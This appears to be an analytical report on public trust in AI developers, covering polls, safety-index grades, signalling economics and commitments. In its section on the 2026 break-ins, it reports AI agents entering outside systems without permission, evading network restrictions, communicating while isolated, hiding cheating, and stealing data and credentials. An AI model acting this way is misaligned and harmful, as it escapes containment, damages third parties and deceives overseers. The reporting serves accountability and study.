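Surveys of less famous executives are hard to interpret. CNBC and Generation Lab asked about a thousand Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. More than three quarters did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026). *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman and 71% did not trust Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. But in co/efficient's poll of voters, Amodei had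 the best net score of the three, at −33, compared with −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg.

Age could explain the disagreement, but so could how the polls counted people who didn't recognise a name. If young people who had never heard of Amodei answered "don't trust", he would look worse than better-known executives. In a net score, anyone who gave no opinion of him would have pulled his result towards zero. The CNBC figure is therefore weak evidence that young Americans have looked at Amodei's conduct and disapproved.

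Political donations by AI companies bother many voters. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that about 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterm elections. Roughly three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI-backed political committees. The poll didn't ask whether donations would make people less likely to use a company's products. Committees tied to OpenAI and committees tied to Anthropic have both spent heavily, so a general objection to AI money in politics wouldn't favour either company.

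There is even less evidence about advertising. Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" in the same week that OpenAI was criticised for deciding to put adverts in ChatGPT. DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* claims that audiences responded well to the line, but gives no measurement of its effect. Even a measured effect would be ambiguous, because a viewer might conclude that Anthropic has better values than OpenAI or might just want an assistant without adverts.

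People form opinions of assistants they have never tried based on who owns them. Meta AI was the only brand in Morning Consult's data that most non-users of AI had a view about, probably because they already knew Facebook. A well-known owner helps an assistant only if people like that owner. In a survey of 1,177 Americans in September 2025, Caliber's *Few People Trust AI* found relatively solid reputations for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while Meta scored lowest for trust and liking. Google's reputation may help Gemini, whose net trust rose six points in the year to April 2026 while most of its rivals lost trust.

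A company's home country might matter too, but these surveys offer only a hint of it. In Morning Consult's data, 68% of respondents had no opinion of DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and the same share had no opinion of Perplexity, which is American. But 16% distrusted DeepSeek, compared with 12% for Perplexity. The difference could reflect suspicion of China, but the two companies also differ in their products and news coverage, and Morning Consult's question didn't cover people's reasons.

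Trust varies much more by country. ChatGPT's net trust was 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. People in some countries give more favourable survey answers in general, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI is the same company everywhere, so its conduct alone can't explain the differences.

People react strongly to news of harm. Slingshot Strategies told survey respondents that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without consent, and more than 23,000 of children. Outrage and disgust were the most common response, at 34%, and 13% said they hadn't heard of the incident. The survey measured reactions to a description of the harm, so it doesn't show how much the original reports changed people's opinion of xAI. Morning Consult found that xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points in the year to April 2026,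 the largest fall among ten AI brands. But Perplexity fell by 5.4 and Meta AI by 5, so the incident may have had little to do with xAI's decline.

Many people are suspicious of companies' own accounts of their values. Only 13% of Americans told Morning Consult in May that AI companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products might cause. When Verasight asked why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry, 43% said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. In Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, 44% said that safety guardrails would increase their trust, more than chose any other measure, but a company that announces new guardrails still has to convince people that it is sincere.

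### Anthropic and OpenAI in the Axios Harris poll

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies each year. In 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, while the gap between the parties for Anthropic was 1 point.

In December 2025, Harris asked 6,226 adults to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, and used their answers to choose the hundred companies to rank. A separate sample of 18,523 adults then rated companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, with about 325 people rating each company. Axios (2026) says each person rated three companies on seven aspects of reputation, while The Harris Poll (2026) says each rated two companies on six aspects. The sample sizes fit two companies per person better, since a hundred companies with about 325 raters each would need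 about 32,500 ratings, and 18,523 people rating two each would supply about 37,000.

The ratings date from 13 February to 3 March, which overlaps the Pentagon dispute. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its contract on Friday 27 February. The survey ran for 14 days before that date and five days from it onward. The ranking is therefore not a clean measure of Anthropic's reputation before the dispute, and it does not measure the dispute's effect. There is also no earlier score for comparison, because 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the poll, according to The Washington Times (2026).

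With so few raters, small party gaps are unreliable. If a company's 325 raters included 110 Democrats and 110 Republicans, and scores within each party had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on the party gap would be about five points in either direction. OpenAI's 12-point gap would be well outside that margin, but Anthropic's real gap could easily be several points rather than the 1 point measured.

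Harris removed "values" and "good causes" from its ranking formula in 2026, and kept trust and character alongside business trajectory. A company could rank well partly because people expect it to succeed, so a high rank doesn't specifically measure its values.

The result also describes only people who know the company. In May, co/efficient found that voters as a whole viewed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI negatively, by margins of 20 to 42 points. Of those voters, 60% used AI rarely or never. Anthropic can have a good reputation among people who know it and a bad one among voters in general. But Morning Consult, which also polled the general public, found slightly more trust in Anthropic than distrust that spring, so limiting a poll to people who know the company can't fully explain the difference. The polls also asked different questions, and people may say they view an AI company unfavourably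 without saying they distrust it.

### Party politics and question wording

Republicans now think better of most AI companies than Democrats do. Harris finds that this reverses the last decade's pattern, when technology companies were more popular with Democrats. The gap between the parties on OpenAI was only 1 point in 2024. Morning Consult found a similar split in average net trust across ten AI brands. In April 2026 it was near 18 among Republicans and 7.4 among Democrats, whose score had been above 12 in October. Harris attributes the change to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's support for AI. Both are plausible, but these scores alone aren't enough to test them.

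John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, says all the AI companies it covers except Anthropic have shifted to the right. Anthropic has no earlier score, so the poll can show that its party gap was small in 2026, but not whether it stayed small while the other companies' gaps grew.

On the day Anthropic lost its contract, Donald Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company". A Republican who knew nothing else about Anthropic might treat that as a reason to distrust it. The ITIF poll took place two days before his remark. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers 1,541 registered voters surveyed afterwards, from 8 to 12 March. The last column gives the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

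| Poll | View favouring the company | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | 67 | 73 | 65 | 8 |
| ITIF | AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance | 53 | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| ITIF, people aware of the dispute | Penalising Anthropic is government overreach | 50 | 57 | 39 | 18 |
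| Change Research | Sides with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | 47 | 78 | 14 | 64 |

Most Republicans agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits when the question named no company or politician. When Change Research asked people to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. Overall support for the company fell by only 20 points from the first row of the table to the last, but the gap between the parties grew eightfold, so a campaign that quoted only the overall figures would miss most of the disagreement.

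Hegseth's name may explain part of the difference, but other things changed as well. Trump had attacked Anthropic in the meantime, and Change Research surveyed registered voters rather than all adults. The questions also differed. A person can think that companies should set limits in general and still believe that a company with a $200 million government contract should do what the government asks. Some Trump voters in the Change Research survey gave that reason.

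A fair test would split one sample at random and ask both halves the same question, naming a politician in only one version. Verasight did this with a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 64% when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the sponsor and 69% when it said only "a Senator". That difference is close to what chance could produce in samples of about 850. Verasight's published breakdown is by age rather than party, so larger shifts in opposite directions among supporters of different parties could have cancelled out.

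The answer options also affect the results. Change Research also asked a more general question about what should happen if an AI company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology anyway, and 23% wanted them to compromise. In a similar question, ITIF asked people to choose between a company's right to restrict its technology and full military access, and 53% sided with the company and 29% with the military. Change Research's compromise option probably drew supporters from both sides.

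Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found the same effect in surveys about AI in general. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Without it, many of that 37% would have had to pick a side. That makes it risky to compare a developer's rating in one poll with a rival's in another.

Polls from October and November 2026 mostly ask about AI as a whole. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Democrats were still more likely to say this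 than Republicans (63% to 47%). In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked about AI leaders as a group. None of these polls shows whether opinions of particular developers changed after the summer, and more favourable views of AI may not help every company equally.

### How use and trust affect each other

Once people have used an assistant, they can draw on their own experience. Zou asked AI users to rank assistants by trustworthiness, then compared each pair of assistants using only the people who had ranked both.

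| Pair | People who ranked both | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 592 | Claude, 59% to 41% |
| Claude and Gemini | 535 | Claude, 66% to 34% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 1,081 | ChatGPT, 60% to 40% |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 556 | ChatGPT, 61% to 39% |
| Gemini and Copilot | 574 | Gemini, 57% to 43% |

Claude's lead over ChatGPT is too large to be sampling error, but it comes from less than a third of the sample, whom Zou describes as having experience of both assistants. Most people start with ChatGPT, so those who also use Claude usually sought it out, and some may have done so because they already trusted it more. ChatGPT users who never felt the need for Claude aren't in the comparison.

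Rankings also don't show how much people trust AI companies, because someone who distrusts all of them still has to put one first. Among each major assistant's users, only 35% to 37% expressed trust in AI broadly.

Zou then compared each assistant's users with people who knew of it but didn't use it. Among non-users, 41% ranked Claude among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of users. For ChatGPT, the shares were 54% of non-users and about 78% of users. Gemini had the highest share among non-users, at 60%.

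From this Zou concludes that smaller assistants have to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini also benefit from their makers' reputations. The figures for ChatGPT and Claude suggest a simpler description. Their users trust them about equally, but the gap between users and non-users is wider for Claude because non-users trust it less. Zou also says that the large companies' reputations roughly match or exceed their users' experience, which is hard to reconcile with a 24-point gap for ChatGPT.

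Using an assistant could raise trust in its developer in several ways. A person may expect the worst from an unfamiliar assistant and relax after months without an unpleasant surprise. Users can also learn something about the company from whether it puts adverts in the answers or makes its privacy settings easy to find. But good answers are mainly evidence of a good product, and users who trust a company because of them may be crediting it with values they haven't observed. People also like to think they have chosen well, and might rate an assistant as more trustworthy just because they use it.

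Trust could equally lead to use. Someone who approved of Anthropic's refusal might have downloaded Claude for that reason, and would have ranked it highly before using it. Other people might both use and trust Claude for another reason, such as working in software, where colleagues recommend it.

Zou's figures are consistent with trust leading to use or use leading to trust. Going by her survey, about 430 of every 1,000 AI users who have heard of Claude use it, and 327 of those 430 put it in their top three for trust. Of the 570 who don't use it, 234 put it in their top three. If use had no effect on trust, these figures would mean that 58% of the people who trusted Claude took it up (327 of 561), compared with 23% of those who didn't trust it (103 of 439). It would not be surprising if people were two and a half times as likely to use an assistant they trusted.

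Suppose instead that trust has no effect on who takes up Claude. The 430 users would have started like everyone else, with 41%, or about 176 people, ranking it in their top three. Using it would then have led another 151 to rank it there. Both accounts produce the same survey results, as would many mixtures of the two. Asking more people the same questions wouldn't help, because a single survey can't show whether trust or use came first.

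Industry-wide trends don't show whether using chatbots raises trust in AI brands either. Chatbot use kept growing through April 2026, but Morning Consult's average net trust in AI brands peaked in October 2025 and then fell. If use strongly raised trust, we might expect trust to have kept rising too. But the newest users may have been more sceptical to begin with, and bad news about AI could have outweighed good experiences.

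Zou suggests a trial or a survey that follows the same people over time. In a trial, researchers could give free Claude subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users and ask everyone to rank the assistants again a few months later. Because the subscriptions would be assigned at random, if that half ranked Claude higher than the other half did, it would show that access to Claude had raised trust. To test whether trust leads to use, researchers could give a random half of another group accurate information about Anthropic's conduct and then record which assistants everyone used.

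## How closely a developer's reputation matches its conduct

Accurate information about a developer's conduct is hard to get because users see the product and the publicity but not most of the internal decisions that make a developer careful or careless.

### Why users cannot see how careful a developer is

Economists distinguish products by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can check the colour of a coat before paying, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. The buyer of a credence good can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, because a driver whose car runs well again still doesn't know whether the part the mechanic replaced needed replacing.

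People can judge how helpful an assistant is after a few weeks of use, but its developer's care is a credence good, which means they can't judge it even after using the product. Much of that care is taken before release, when the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, protects it from theft and decides who can stop a launch. A developer could skip all of these steps and users would see no difference in everyday tasks such as writing emails.

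Users learn little about a developer's conduct from their own experience because serious failures are rare. Suppose a careless developer's assistant gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million, and a careful developer's in one in ten million. Someone who has 2,000 conversations a year has a 0.2% chance of seeing such an answer from the first assistant and a 0.02% chance from the second. Almost everyone would finish the year with the same impression of both. The victims may also not be customers, for example when someone uses the assistant to plan a fraud against a stranger.

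Specialists see more than users do, but they also depend on what companies publish. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers on safety and is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index leaves out how much developers spend on protecting their models from theft because they rarely disclose it. The institute also says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

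### What makes a signal believable

When buyers can't check a product's quality, a good seller can try to prove it by doing something a bad seller wouldn't copy. In a 1973 paper about job applicants, the economist Michael Spence worked out when this succeeds. In his example, employers would pay productive workers 2 and unproductive workers 1 if they could tell them apart. Education doesn't improve anyone's work, but it is easier for productive workers, so an amount that costs an unproductive worker 1.5 costs a productive worker only 0.75. If employers pay 2 to anyone with that much education and 1 to everyone else, only productive workers gain by getting it, so employers can rely on the qualification.

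A signal of care can distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones only if a careful company would gain more from it than it spends, while a careless company would spend more than it gains. Even an expensive signal can fail this test. For example, if a reputation for care is worth $100 million, a $50 million advertising campaign about safety pays off for both kinds of company, so it doesn't help customers tell them apart.

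Publishing a principle takes almost no effort. In September, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never expand their scope without authorisation, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), but a company that didn't mean this could have published the same words. Principles are more informative when breaking them is expensive. Under a 2025 California law, a large developer that violates its own safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). If a violation had a one in five chance of leading to the full fine, its expected cost would be $200,000, which is too little to deter a careless company from publishing a framework it doesn't intend to follow.

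Refusing a contract costs much more. Suppose a contract would earn $150 million in profit, and a careful developer would give up to $90 million to avoid work it considers wrong. Refusing would then cost the careful developer a net $60 million, compared with $150 million for a developer that doesn't mind the work.

| Value of the reputation gained by refusing | Careful developer's net result | Careless developer's net result | Who refuses |
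|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | −$20 million | −$110 million | Neither |
| $100 million | +$40 million | −$50 million | Only the careful one |
| $200 million | +$140 million | +$50 million | Both |

The last row is a problem for customers who want to reward good conduct. If they reward refusals generously enough, companies that don't share their values will also refuse, and customers will no longer be able to tell from a refusal which companies share them. The first row shows that accepting a contract doesn't prove a company is careless.

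Anthropic lost a $200 million contract when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. Outsiders don't know how much goodwill Anthropic expected in return, so they can't tell whether it expected to gain or lose overall. A company that refuses before anyone knows how the public will react gives better evidence of its values than one that copies the refusal after seeing it rewarded. But the refusal is evidence only about the uses the company refused, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic for other military work.

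Delaying a release can cost a developer revenue, but a company whose model isn't finished, or that lacks the computing power to serve it, loses little by waiting and can describe the delay as caution. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises the model. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because of the model's ability to find security flaws, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The announcement alone doesn't show whether this restriction lost Anthropic much revenue. A developer could make its claim of caution more convincing by saying in advance which test result would stop a release, and then publishing the actual result.

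An outside audit fits Spence's model best, provided that careless companies fail it. Suppose the auditor charges $10 million, and a careless company would need another $120 million of safety work to pass. If passing brings in $100 million, a careful company gains $90 million, while the careless one would lose $30 million and so doesn't seek the audit. If passing brought in $200 million, the careless company would pay for the work and pass too. Customers could then no longer tell from the audit which company cared about safety, but both companies would have done the safety work.

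Existing audits fall well short of this. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets an independent review of its safety evaluations. They noted that OpenAI and Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, pay outside testers, and that Anthropic has "no independent audit". OpenAI disclosed that it had used a model widely inside the company for some time before outsiders finished testing it. A careless developer has much less to fear from an auditor that it chooses and pays, and that needs its permission to publish, than from an independent one.

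### Independent safety grades

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute still listed as current in early December, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards and deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six.

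| Company | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
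| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Some results were closer than the letter grades show. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, though one passage of the institute's report lists its grade as a C+.

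The index partly measures openness. The four companies that didn't answer the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. xAI had always answered before, and it fell from fourth to seventh in the edition for which it didn't. Careless companies may be more likely to ignore a survey, but even a careful company that ignored it would give the reviewers less to credit. The order at the top doesn't depend on the information-sharing grades, though, since averaging the other five published grades leaves the first four companies in the same places.

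Some indicators reflect opinions about policy. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could reject that call and still test its models thoroughly. One of the seven reviewers runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and the index grades companies on their policy positions. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one of them changed the result.

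Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, NDTV reports. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so the objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of its model. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has neither.

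eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. They also don't reflect the summer's break-ins, which came to light after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

The public's views partly match these grades. Among people with an opinion, Morning Consult found the most trust in Gemini, followed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The index has the same order except that Google drops from first to third. But with only five companies, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. Gemini may also benefit from Google's reputation for other products, which is little evidence of how the company tests AI models. The Harris poll ranked Anthropic 53 places above OpenAI, a much more striking gap than the index's 0.38 points, or about one step on the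 letter scale.

The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. For customers to apply that pressure, more of them would have to know about the index or read news coverage based on it.

### Whether companies kept their commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

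OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%. xAI and DeepSeek did not sign, so they have no score.

A company can score low without having broken its word, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no public evidence. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft, possibly because they had good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce them. Meta earned its point on child protection by partnering with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

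A promise to publish a document is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't control. Eight hadn't published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One was the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the AI Safety Index found that it still had none in 2026.

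The frameworks that do exist are often too vague to test. Stelling and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, compared twelve of them with risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" pausing development, which doesn't commit it to pausing. The AI Safety Index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, so its finding that Anthropic's is the best isn't fully independent.

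Companies can also change a commitment before anyone checks whether they kept it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks. In 64% of the cases where a commitment changed materially, the company didn't say in its account of the revision which commitment had changed and in which direction. This was more common for weakened commitments (70%) than for strengthened ones (52%). In 30% of all material changes, the company didn't mention the change at all. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its main framework since version 2.2, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. But Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier texts of a second framework, so readers can't check its list of changes to that framework.

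Zhu used a model from the Claude family for the first round of coding, then reviewed about a third of its decisions individually. Nobody else coded the documents independently, and the study includes Claude's developer. The large gap between companies that publish marked-up copies and companies that publish nothing doesn't depend on the coding, but the exact percentages do.

### The 2026 break-ins

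In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents from four developers had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as running programs.

| Developer | What its agents entered | How the public found out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models | Hugging Face reported an attack, and OpenAI later said its agents were responsible | 16 July, then by 22 July |
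| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic's own statement | 30 July |
| Meta | Another company | Meta's own statement | By 26 August |
| Google | Three companies | A report in The Wall Street Journal | By 18 September |

*Who Can Say No?* presents an international scientific panel's findings that OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and security tests, communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and tried to hide that they had cheated. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) covered OpenAI's admission on 22 July. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident quiet.

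OpenAI then invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Adevărul's *Sute de agenți AI au scăpat de sub control* reports that they found about 700 agents had taken part, a number that OpenAI's report left out. A careless developer would want to avoid an outside audit that publishes what its own account omits.

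*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic's breaches went back to April and that the company found them in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its past tests. Because of a configuration error, Claude had internet access during tests that were supposed to be offline, and it attacked real systems that it mistook for part of the exercise. Anthropic could probably have stayed silent for longer than OpenAI, so its disclosure counts in its favour. But it took about three months to notice that its model had stolen data and credentials. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in cybersecurity would see this as "sloppy".

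The Meta and Google cases are less well documented. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a BBC report of Meta's statement and a Reuters summary of the Journal's story about Google. The Journal's story appeared before Google had made any statement, which suggests that Google was less open than the others, but Google may have told the affected companies or the authorities privately. In September, press reports described a fourth Anthropic incident and attempts by OpenAI's agents to probe US government websites.

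Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are also the top four companies in the AI Safety Index, so a high grade didn't mean that a company could keep its agents contained. Nobody has reported a break-in by agents from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, but that doesn't show that these companies are safer. They may run fewer tests of this kind, use less capable models or not check what happened.

It isn't clear whether the incidents changed anyone's opinion of these developers, because the autumn polls mostly asked about AI in general. Takvim's *Yapay zekada büyük güvenlik krizi* cites a Marquette University poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 69% used it, but there is no earlier result to compare this with. The small September improvement in Navigator Research's polling suggests the news didn't cause a lasting collapse in public opinion.

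Repeating Morning Consult's trust question after the summer would be a good test. Polls of 2,000 people each could detect a fall of about three points in trust in OpenAI. A similar fall for Perplexity, which had no known incident, would suggest that people had turned against the whole industry.

### Why disclosure can make an open company look worse

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happened, what share the developer found, and what share of those became public. Suppose one developer has four incidents in a year, finds three and reports them all. Another has twelve, finds three because it rarely looks, and reports one. The public would hear about three incidents at the first developer and one at the second, even though the second had three times as many incidents as the first.

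Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, made a similar point to Gallagher and colleagues. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," he said, adding that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is.

In theory, customers could correct for this by treating silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers know a seller has relevant information and assume the worst when it says nothing, almost every seller has a reason to disclose. The best seller discloses to avoid being taken for average, the next best then has to do the same, and eventually only the worst is silent. This doesn't work when buyers don't know whether the seller has any information. A developer that reports no break-ins may have had none, may be hiding some, or may never have checked its records. If customers punish developers for any break-ins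 they hear about, a developer is better off not checking.

Incident rates would be a fairer way to compare developers than incident counts. Anthropic said it had run 141,006 security evaluations and that Claude had reached the internet and attacked real systems in a handful of them. If other developers also published how many comparable tests they had run, people could tell whether a company had more incidents only because it did more testing. A requirement to report serious incidents would help too, as long as someone outside the company checked that it was looking for them.

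A company that promptly reports a break-in shows that it is honest about its failures, but its precautions still failed. Users who care about privacy may reasonably give more weight to the failure than to the honesty.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a company as more careful about safety than its conduct warrants. To show that a company has done this, a critic needs a claim specific enough to be false, and evidence from outside the company that its conduct fell short while it was still making the claim. To show that the company deceived people, the critic also needs evidence that it knew the claim was false, because its managers may have believed it.

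The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause development. A company that weakens a pledge is safety-washing if it keeps taking credit for the old one, or if it changes the text quietly and lets people believe the old pledge still stands. Weakening a pledge openly is not safety-washing in itself.

The table shows the same test applied to one claim from each of five developers. Most of the evidence comes from the institute and its reviewers.

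| Developer | Claim | Evidence against it | What a critic would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It sets limits on military uses of Claude | Asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used Claude | Evidence that the military used Claude in a way Anthropic forbids |
| OpenAI | It supports institutions that could slow AI development | It opposed a California safety law and has a connection to the political committee Leading the Future | Evidence that it opposes such institutions, and not just particular laws |
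| Google | Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, speaks publicly about the dangers of AI | Reviewers called the company "largely uncooperative on policy" | A definite promise by Google that its lobbying contradicts |
| Meta | It has a policy to protect whistleblowers | It has enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases | A case in which it punished someone whom the policy covers |
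| xAI | Its framework sets limits on dangerous capabilities | No procedure connects those limits to decisions about releasing models | A release that went ahead after a model crossed a limit |

The evidence is incomplete in all five cases. xAI's case would be the easiest to settle, since one documented release would be enough. Anthropic's is hard to settle because the evidence would have to come from military operations, which are mostly secret, and even the company may not have it.

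One of the institute's reviewers accused the industry more broadly of promoting products as safer than the alternatives when companies barely differ on the largest risks. The grades support this for the three leaders, since Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind got a D. An advertisement presenting any of the three as the safe choice on those risks would go beyond the evidence.

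Mistral has the lowest score in the index, but it is hard to accuse of safety-washing because it has published no safety framework and its leaders play down the risks of advanced AI. If customers punish companies only for breaking promises, developers can protect their reputations by promising less.

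## What people say they would pay or give up

Customers can reward a careful developer only if some of them would pay more, or accept a weaker assistant, because of who makes it. Asking people whether they would do this works badly, because they can say yes without having to follow through, and saying yes sounds good. Economists prefer to have people choose between products that differ in several ways, and infer from the choices how much each difference matters. Researchers have run such experiments on AI assistants, mostly to study privacy and price. None of the published experiments seems to have varied how the developer behaves.

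### How a choice experiment prices a feature

In a choice experiment, each participant chooses from a series of short menus. One might offer assistant A for $20 a month and assistant B for $15, with a rating of each assistant's answers and a description of its developer. The researcher varies price, quality and description independently to separate their effects.

The usual analysis assumes that people pick the option with the highest utility, a number for how much they like it overall:

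$$U = a \cdot \text{Quality} - b \cdot \text{Price} + c \cdot \text{Values} + \varepsilon$$

Quality is a rating out of ten, Price is in dollars a month, and Values is the person's rating of the developer's values on a five-point scale. The researcher estimates the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from the choices. The last term, ε, stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as liking one app's design.

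Raising Values by one point adds *c* to utility, and raising the price by *x* dollars subtracts *bx*. These changes cancel out when *x* equals *c*/*b*, so *c*/*b* is the person's willingness to pay for one more point of perceived values. Dividing *c* by *a* instead gives the amount of quality they would give up for that point.

Suppose *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.20. A point of perceived values is then worth 0.20/0.05, or $4 a month, and people would give up two thirds of a quality point for it. To turn the weights into market shares, the standard model (a conditional logit) assumes a particular bell-shaped distribution for ε. If A's utility exceeds B's by *d*, leaving out ε, then

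$$\text{Share choosing A} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose assistants A and B both cost $20, people think equally well of their developers, and A is one quality point better. A's lead is 0.30, so 57% of people choose it. If a scandal then lowers people's opinion of A's developer by two points, the lead becomes 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. About 10 in every 100 people would switch to B, reducing A's share to 47.5%, and A's developer would have to cut its price by $8 to restore it.

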